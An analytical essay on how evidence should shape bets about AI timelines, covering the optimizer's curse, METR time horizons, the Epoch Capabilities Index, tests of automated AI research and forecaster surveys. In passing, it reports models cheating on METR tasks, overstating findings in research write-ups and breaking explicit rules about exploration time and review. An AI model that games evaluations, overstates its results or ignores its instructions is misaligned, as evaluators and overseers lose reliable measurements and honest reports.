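The threshold does not depend on the weight of the evidence. For anyone with a precise credence of 1/2 in heads for both coins, a bet on either has the same expected value. But weight does affect the value of waiting for more evidence. If a bet wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails, seeing one toss before deciding is worth about 17 cents for the untested coin and about half a cent for the tested one.

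Waiting also leaves less time to act, and how much this matters depends on how far away AI is. A year spent gathering evidence matters little if AI is decades away, but it uses up half the available time if AI is two years away. A person with little evidence therefore has a reason to investigate before committing themselves, but the leverage argument is a reason to keep the investigation short.

Many people also care about weight when waiting is impossible. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies that it is less probable.

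A set of probabilities can represent these people's preference for bets with known chances. But Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have a simpler explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People may suspect that anyone who offers them a bet has an advantage, for instance by having filled the urn. This explanation requires no special attitude to unknown chances, and the same suspicion would be sensible toward Pascal's mugger.

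The width of a person's range of credences does not measure the weight of their evidence when that evidence conflicts. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, a person who hears them has more evidence than before but may still have a wide range. Many arguments about AI timelines also have a good deal of evidence on each side.

### Estimates that look best partly by luck

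The threshold treats *a*, *b* and the prior odds as known, but people have to estimate them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option can rank highest because it is good or because someone overestimated it, so the top-ranked options include a disproportionate number of overestimates.

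In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 units. Smith and Winkler then moved the true values further apart. A mistake in their simulation made the disappointment seem to shrink faster than it does, and they published the right figures in a 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

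| Separation between true values, in units of the error | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the options differ by a fifth of the typical error, the highest estimate's lead is mostly noise, so choosing it finds the best option only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for picking at random.

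People need not ignore the ranking. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, emphasises that the curse makes people too optimistic about the option they choose but does not necessarily make the choice a bad one. If the options are equally uncertain and a person has to pick one, the top-ranked option is still the best guess. But such a small lead should not persuade anyone to leave a degree course or make some other major change, and it is even weaker evidence if one estimate is much noisier than the other.

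In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated this second problem with thirty charitable projects, whose true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved. Half were "grounded", with estimates off by about 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with estimates off by about 200. Neither kind was better on average. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Choosing only among the grounded projects saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

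Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior guess, and to move noisy estimates further. The fraction of the estimate to keep is:

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

This comes to 0.8 for the grounded projects and 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2 for the speculative ones. With a prior guess of zero, a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high as a grounded project's to rank equally with it. In titotal's simulation, the correction led to the right choice between the best-looking grounded and speculative projects about 75% of the time.

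The correction is harder to use outside a simulation because nobody observes the true effects and the errors separately. Errors shared by all the options also weaken the winner's curse, so someone who treats them as independent will correct too much. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, such as estimating the winner's value accurately or avoiding regret about the choice.

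Estimates of leverage are vulnerable to the curse. People have some experience of careers and research projects that take five or ten years to produce results, but none of working with one year left before transformative AI. Guesses about leverage in that situation are likely to be noisy, and therefore likely to be among the highest on any list of estimates.

### Why the most extreme hypothesis need not win

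The leverage argument does not necessarily favour the shortest timeline anyone can take seriously, even though work matters more the less time there is. The invented figures below show why.

| When transformative AI arrives | Credence | Leverage | Credence × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one year | 2% | 5 | 0.10 |
| In two to five years | 28% | 3 | 0.84 |
| Later | 70% | 1 | 0.70 |

The one-year hypothesis has the highest leverage but ranks last. Its leverage is less than twice that of the middle window, while its probability is only one-fourteenth as high. To rank first, it would need either a leverage above 42 or evidence that favours it over each of the other windows by a Bayes factor above 8.4.

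Moving to a more extreme hypothesis strengthens a wager only if leverage rises by a larger factor than probability falls. Pascal's mugger can always meet this condition by promising more, but a person working on AI can't always do so, because there is a limit to how much more good they could do in one year than in another.

The middle window beats the later one, but only narrowly. Suppose the credence in the first window stays at 2% and some of the middle window's credence moves to the later one. If *m* is the credence in the middle window, the two products are equal when:

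3 × *m* = 1 × (0.98 − *m*)

This gives *m* = 0.245, so the middle window loses its lead if its probability falls below 24.5%. Evidence for late arrival with a Bayes factor just over 1.2 would remove that lead, and so would a new estimate that put the middle window's leverage below 2.5.

Correcting for noise also nearly removes the middle window's lead. Suppose the prior guess for leverage is 1 in every window, and a cautious person gives the middle estimate a weight of 0.8 and the one-year estimate a weight of 0.2, with the remaining weight on the prior. The adjusted leverages are (0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 1) = 2.6 for the middle window and (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.8 for the one-year window. The middle window's product falls to 0.73, against 0.70 for the later one, and the one-year product falls to 0.04. The middle and later windows are now too close for the difference to justify much, but the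 one-year window remains far behind.

Other numbers can put the earliest window first, as they did in Levin's table for Multiplier. If the multiplier had been below about 1.7 instead of 3, the period before 2029 would have ranked below 2029–2032.

People can also choose work that helps in more than one window. In the invented example, work designed for the middle window alone is worth 0.84. Work that is 60% as effective but useful whenever AI arrives is worth 0.6 × (0.10 + 0.84 + 0.70) = 0.98. So even when every estimate is correct, aiming at the most probable or most urgent window may be a poor choice.

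### Tests for evidence that can break a tie

Evidence can break a tie only if it is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other. People who expect advanced AI early and people who expect it late may both predict that AI systems will improve this year, so improvement alone hardly favors either view. A particular rate of improvement might favor one. Similarly, reports of answered prayers do little to favor one religion over another if both lead people to expect such reports.

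Alan Musgrave made a related point in the philosophy of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he held that a theory's prediction is novel if its best existing rival does not make it. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, accounted for a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that did not follow straightforwardly from Newton's mechanics. Astronomers already knew about the peculiarity, but it still helped to decide between the theories.

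Evidence is also much less useful if someone chose it to suit the wager. When an AI system has a 60% chance of passing a test if S is true and a 30% chance if L is true, one pass has a Bayes factor of 2. But if an advocate of short timelines runs ten independent tests of this kind and reports only one of the passes, the report has a Bayes factor of only about 1.03, because the chance of at least one pass is over 99.9% if S is true and about 97% if L is true. The audience needs to know how many tests were run and the results of the others.

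A person can also tailor the hypothesis to the evidence. Karl Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduces it to deal with a particular difficulty and it cannot be tested independently. A god invented to reverse Pascal's payoffs fits this description. So does a forecaster's excuse that a missed date was correct except for an undetectable delay.

Patrick Maher's thought experiment suggests why predicting results in advance is more impressive than accounting for them afterwards. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, repeats them and predicts heads on the hundredth. Another person predicts the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Both have the same theory about the sequence, but most people would trust the second person's prediction of the last toss more, because getting 99 right in advance, unlike repeating known results, is strong evidence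 of a reliable method.

Keynes thought it made no difference in itself whether a hypothesis was proposed before or after the data were seen. He thought people who propose one beforehand usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis. Colin Howson's urn example supports him. Suppose someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and 30% are black. Those draws give good support to the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though the person used them to build it. *State of the field* reports that even philosophers who give predictions extra weight now largely agree that a theory gets some support from evidence it was built to fit.

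A forecast fitted to past data can be good evidence, provided there is reason to think the same process will continue. Howson's inference works because the urn does not change between draws. A good fit to past data cannot show whether the process behind AI progress is stable enough to support the same kind of inference.

Finally, it helps if people can check the evidence against later events. Evidence can have a large Bayes factor without this, but people who disagree about the factor's size, as they might over a first-century letter, then can't find out who was closer. Two forecasters who disagree about what a test result implies for next year can wait a year, and after enough such cases others can see whose judgement to trust.

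Some checks can settle one comparison without helping with another. If a year passes without transformative AI, the one-year hypothesis in the invented example is false. Its 2% goes to the other two windows in proportion to their probabilities, which raises them to about 28.6% and 71.4%. The odds between them are still 2:5, so with the same leverages the middle window keeps its narrow lead. To choose between those two, people need observations that the two hypotheses predict differently, and need them before the middle window closes.

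## Capability trends as evidence about AI timelines

Early and late timelines could predict different rates of AI progress, which researchers measure with almost every major release. The two trends that get most of the attention are METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete and Epoch AI's score, which combines dozens of tests. Both trends are steep, but many people who expect AI to transform the world late also expected that, so the measurements favour early timelines by less than their slopes suggest.

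### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model may finish a task much sooner than the expert would.

To estimate a horizon, METR first times people with relevant expertise as they do the tasks. In the original suite, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), these were all software engineering or research tasks and took people between one second and 16 hours. Each model then attempts every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *k* sets how steep the curve is, then:

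probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 1/2. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon. According to the forum user tdko, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% chance at tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance at tasks of 25 minutes. A curve through those two points gives it about a 13% chance at a task ten times as long as its horizon. A model with a one-week horizon would therefore complete some month-long tasks and fail at many that take a person a day.

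METR then plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. A straight line on that plot means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

### Growth rates and error bars

The estimated doubling time for the length of software tasks AI can complete depends on the year the trend is measured from. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, the long-run doubling time did not change, but the recent ones became shorter.

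| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107–161) | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR knows the horizons of individual models much less precisely. It estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval of 170 to 729. The new tasks also raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. The longest tasks add the most uncertainty, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others would take.

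By mid-2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's task suite to measure well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in June METR could not produce a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

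METR has since added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and published the update on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

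*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these results depend on the human task times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and allowing for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and that could change the doubling time as well. This possible bias remains untested.

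A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may also not add the same amount of difficulty for AI everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a constant increase, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

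This probably exaggerated progress between 2023 and early 2025, when the record rose from about 4 minutes to an hour, but it can't explain what has happened since. The increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours in November 2026 amounts to 5.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every four months, although the two estimates come from different suites.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

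Most benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, are useful for only a short time, because early models fail nearly all the problems and later ones solve nearly all of them. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, gives the example of SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Scores that high may reflect errors in the test more than differences between models.

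Epoch AI built the first version of the Epoch Capabilities Index by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into a single scale. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and it estimates all the capabilities and difficulties at once. This makes it possible to compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, using other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

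In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. The line rises by 14 points a year. A separate line through ten earlier non-reasoning record-holders, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

Extending the first line to 12 November 2026 gives a score of 168.0, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. To find the interval, Epoch refitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of its data and added the usual scatter of models around the line. Epoch had downloaded its data on 1 September, so the forecast used no later results.

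Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, against a previous record of 169. That is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. Epoch had just switched to a Bayesian scoring method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about a point on average, so it is unclear whether 174 would have fallen just inside or just outside the interval. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is only one data point. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the score later that month, which makes a fluke in one model's score a less likely explanation.

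Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any such measure can show how fast AI is improving. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 160 on an index is as large an improvement as the step from 160 to 170. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. On this view, an increase in the index's yearly gain from 6 points to 14 does not prove that AI itself began to improve more than twice as fast.

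The objection is weaker against a forecast of the index itself. Epoch's line predicted a score, and that prediction could have been wrong whatever a point on the index represents. Lewis's doubts become serious when someone uses the score to predict an event.

### From a time horizon to a date

No score on Epoch's index corresponds to transformative AI, so extending the line does not give a date for it. Time horizons look more promising because people can imagine what a system would do if it could finish a year's work. The calculation is short:

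time until arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and AI must complete tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours), the horizon has to grow 50-fold, which takes about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, the doublings would take 20 months, until July 2028.

The same calculation gives very different dates with other inputs. The 3.6-month row below uses the latest reported rate, and the seven-month row uses the rate since 2019. The twelve-month row shows the result if progress slows.

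| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) | Ten working years (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 |
| 7 months | early 2028 | March 2030 | February 2032 |
| 12 months | December 2028 | July 2032 | November 2035 |

Errors in the current horizon affect the dates less than the choice of row or column does. If the true horizon is 2.3 times higher or lower than 40 hours, each date in the top row moves by about four months. Even the 24-fold disagreement about GPT-5.6 Sol would move them by only about 16 months at that rate.

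The required success rate affects the forecast more than the error in the horizon does. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was about 5.5 times the 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a forecaster who requires 80% success should add about nine months to the top row and 17 months to the middle row.

The table also assumes a constant doubling time. It could lengthen if the resources behind AI progress grow more slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The doubling time could also shorten if AI speeds up its own development. The measured trend includes any effects these factors have had so far, but it can't show how they will balance in 2028.

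The required horizon is the most doubtful input because nobody has measured which horizon, if any, is enough. If one forecaster sets it at a working month and another at ten working years, their forecasts can differ by two years, or by seven if progress slows, even if they agree on every data point METR has published. More precise measurements of today's models would not narrow that difference.

### What a faster trend favours

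Both sides expected AI to improve, so a result helps decide between them only if one side thought it more likely than the other did. Some advocates of very short timelines made testable predictions, and a few of those predictions failed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress was faster than in 2024, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185, but there were no very large jumps. Tdko compared GPT-5 with the *AI 2027* forecast, in which each doubling comes sooner than the one before. The forecast put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, which Tdko took as strong evidence against the forecast.

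Results in 2026 pointed the other way. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite the wide interval, Cotra already thought her forecast was much too conservative. By November the horizon was about a work week, near the top of her range.

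To see how much that surprise should move someone's timeline, suppose a slow, a medium and a fast forecaster expected horizons of 12, 24 and 40 hours, each with about the same proportional spread as Cotra. A result of 40 hours favours the fast forecaster over the medium one by a Bayes factor of only 1.4, because the medium forecaster had also given that result substantial probability. It favours the medium forecaster over the slow one by a factor of about 5. The year's results were therefore better evidence that progress had not stalled than that it had accelerated.

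The effect on timelines is weaker still, because each timeline is compatible with more than one of these paths. The shares below are invented.

| Path in 2026 | Relative probability of a 40-hour horizon | Share of early-AI scenarios | Share of late-AI scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (12 hours expected) | 0.13 | 10% | 40% |
| Medium (24 hours) | 0.70 | 40% | 40% |
| Fast (40 hours) | 1 | 50% | 20% |

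Multiplying each relative probability by its share and adding the results gives 0.79 for early AI and 0.53 for late AI, a Bayes factor of about 1.5. That is enough to reverse a close decision between two bets. It is too small to settle the decision for someone whose credences in early AI range from 0.3 to 0.7, who needs a factor above 7/3 when the stakes are equal. Someone who thinks fast progress on benchmarks is just as likely when transformative AI is decades away should give both columns the same shares, which makes the factor exactly 1.

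Claude Fable 5.2's score was a bigger surprise. If one forecaster had expected 168 and another 171, each with a standard deviation of three points, a score of 174 would favour the second forecast by a factor of about 4.5. But this factor should not simply be multiplied by any factor from the time-horizon evidence, because many of the same models appear in both trends and both measure success on tasks that a computer can check.

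METR's investigation of Anthropic examined something closer to the event that many people forecast. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. It estimated more broadly that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.

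Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The finding therefore supports the views of people who expected a larger speed-up. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly because he had already taken similar reports from the AI companies into account.

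Outsiders can't check how strong this evidence is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to estimate how likely METR would be to reach the same conclusion if AI were not speeding up research much. That estimate is partly a judgement about testimony, although METR, unlike the witnesses to an ancient miracle, can repeat its investigation next year.

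### Can AI do the research itself?

If transformative AI comes through automated AI research, the relevance of METR's long coding tasks to timelines depends largely on whether a model that does well on them can also choose a research problem, notice that an approach is failing and judge whether a result matters.

Epoch AI tested part of this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their improvement is poor evidence about whether they could have invented it.

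*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tests agents on research questions that, unlike that task, have no numerical target. The researchers gave AI agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the answer, a method they call a shadow evaluation. The agents can't look up the result, and the graders know the problem well. In two such trials, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the graders rejected both results.

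Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may prefer answers that resemble their own. Some of the failures were also ordinary. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team in AI as Normal Technology, describes agents that broke explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get their work reviewed and how long the paper could be. Developers may find it easier to fix this rule-breaking than to teach a model which ideas are worth pursuing.

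METR found a similar pattern when it added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models actual work from Epoch. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

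Even where AI clearly speeds up a task, the finished product may not arrive much sooner. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of programmers who use AI. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. As a rough illustration, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and the other work on a release did not speed up, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had originally taken about 36% of the time. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it and getting people to agree.

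AI research has many such parts. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in the work of a leading AI company and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. If Epoch repeats the ratings, the share of these tasks that AI can do would be a more relevant trend to extrapolate than the length of the coding tasks it can complete, although the ratings are judgements.

### Verifiable tasks and open-ended ones

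Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a general explanation for these results in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check success at once, as it can by running a program's tests. It may take years to find out whether a new research direction succeeded, and people may still disagree about the answer.

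Kapoor and his co-authors expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They would therefore predict another doubling of METR's horizon on checkable tasks, and seeing one would give them little reason to expect transformative AI sooner. The gap between coding and software releases also fits their view.

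People who expect AI early can accept that the chasm exists but deny that it will delay AI for long. AI can accelerate research even if people choose the research directions, because thousands of agents can write the code, run the experiments and report which ones worked. Much of AI research is also unusually easy to check, since researchers can measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, even though Anthropic's agents presumably have the same weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues found.

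This reply is strong because Anthropic's index measures the output of a whole research process. Its scores are based on benchmark results, but they could not have risen faster unless the company had also made enough good decisions about what to try. Poor judgement in AI systems has evidently not prevented a large speed-up so far.

Even if AI has doubled the speed of research, the time people take to make decisions could limit further gains. If those decisions take up half of the research process and AI can't shorten them, then infinitely fast help with the other half would only double the speed of the whole. If they take up a tenth, the limit is a tenfold speed-up. A measured doubling is compatible with both cases, which lead to very different timelines. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

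It also matters which event people are forecasting. Slow-moving companies and regulators could delay AI's effects on economic growth for years after AI had automated its own development. They would do much less to delay the danger from a misaligned system inside an AI company, which could arise before most of the economy had changed. Evidence that software releases lag behind coding therefore supports late dates for the economic effects more than for the danger.

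Tests of open-ended work could separate the two views better than another point on either trend line. Suppose someone who expects early AI gives a 50% chance that within a year the researchers who wrote an unpublished paper will accept an agent's answer to its main question, while someone who expects late AI gives 15%. A success would favour early AI by a factor of 3.3, and a year of failures would favour late AI by a factor of 1.7. Nobody has run enough of these tests to plot a trend, but each takes only a few days and some thousands of dollars of computing, so researchers could run dozens before the earliest dates in the table above.

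## Forecasters' combined judgement as evidence

Few people can judge how another doubling on METR's tasks should change their AI timeline, but they can consult the combined forecasts that various organisations collect from thousands of people. A combined forecast helps them choose between betting on early AI and betting on late AI only if the forecasters would probably have answered differently had the truth been different.

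### How surveys, platforms and panels work

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, according to its *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so that worries about risk would not affect who replied. AI Impacts gave most questions to a random fraction of respondents, which let it ask about the same topic in several ways.

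Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combine the distributions into one. Both steps require choices, such as whether to use the mean or the median when combining answers. If three researchers put the chance of some event by 2040 at 90%, 10% and 10%, the mean is 37% but the median is 10%.

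Forecasting platforms are open to anyone. On Metaculus, people can revise their forecasts as often as they like, and the site publishes a running community median.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruits its panels and includes superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts deliberated in four stages over four months. The institute's current Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts new questions to its members every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. The rest were economists and researchers at policy think tanks, so most of these experts do not build AI.

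### Different events, different dates

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year they would expect this if it happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and that costs at most five times as much as human labour.

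Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* concerns a single system that can pass several tests. According to the criteria copied in Manifold's question of the same name, one test is a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to tell the system from a human. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has easier criteria.

AI Impacts asks about two events. The first is high-level machine intelligence, when AI without help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is full automation of labour, when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than humans.

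| Event | Forecasters | When they answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | About 1,700 on Metaculus | Early 2026 | April 2028 |
| General AI | About 1,800 on Metaculus | March 2026 | September 2032 |
| AGI, if the panel agrees that it exists before 2100 | LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| The same | LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI researchers | 2023 | 2047 |
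| Full automation of labour | AI researchers | 2023 | 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey, yet their medians are 69 years apart. If AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it can presumably do every occupation too, so the second event should not come much later than the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this gap as a framing effect, meaning that respondents' answers depend heavily on how the question is put. In *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts describes the results of its next round, from December 2024, as "sooner than we thought".

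The LEAP dates are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be because they assume that the panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80%. Combining this with the median conditional date gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s. The forecasts also span a wide range. The experts' conditional forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. On Metaculus, the general-AI forecast in summer 2025 had a median of July 2032, with a quarter of the probability before December 2027 and a quarter after December 2041.

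Asking what a panel will agree on can also confuse readers. LEAP once asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But someone who was sure progress would be slow, and expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it, would have given the same answer. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*.

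Individual forecasters can also seem to disagree more than they do. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Two days later, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Both could be right, since minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and full automation in 2040. Finding out how far they disagree would require asking them both the same questions.

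### Scoring eighteen months of forecasts

Nobody can score these long-range forecasts yet, but many shorter-range ones can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18.

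| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
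| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most on the first two questions, so typical forecasters missed by even more. The biggest miss was in mathematics, where the researchers' median forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was about 28 years too late. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

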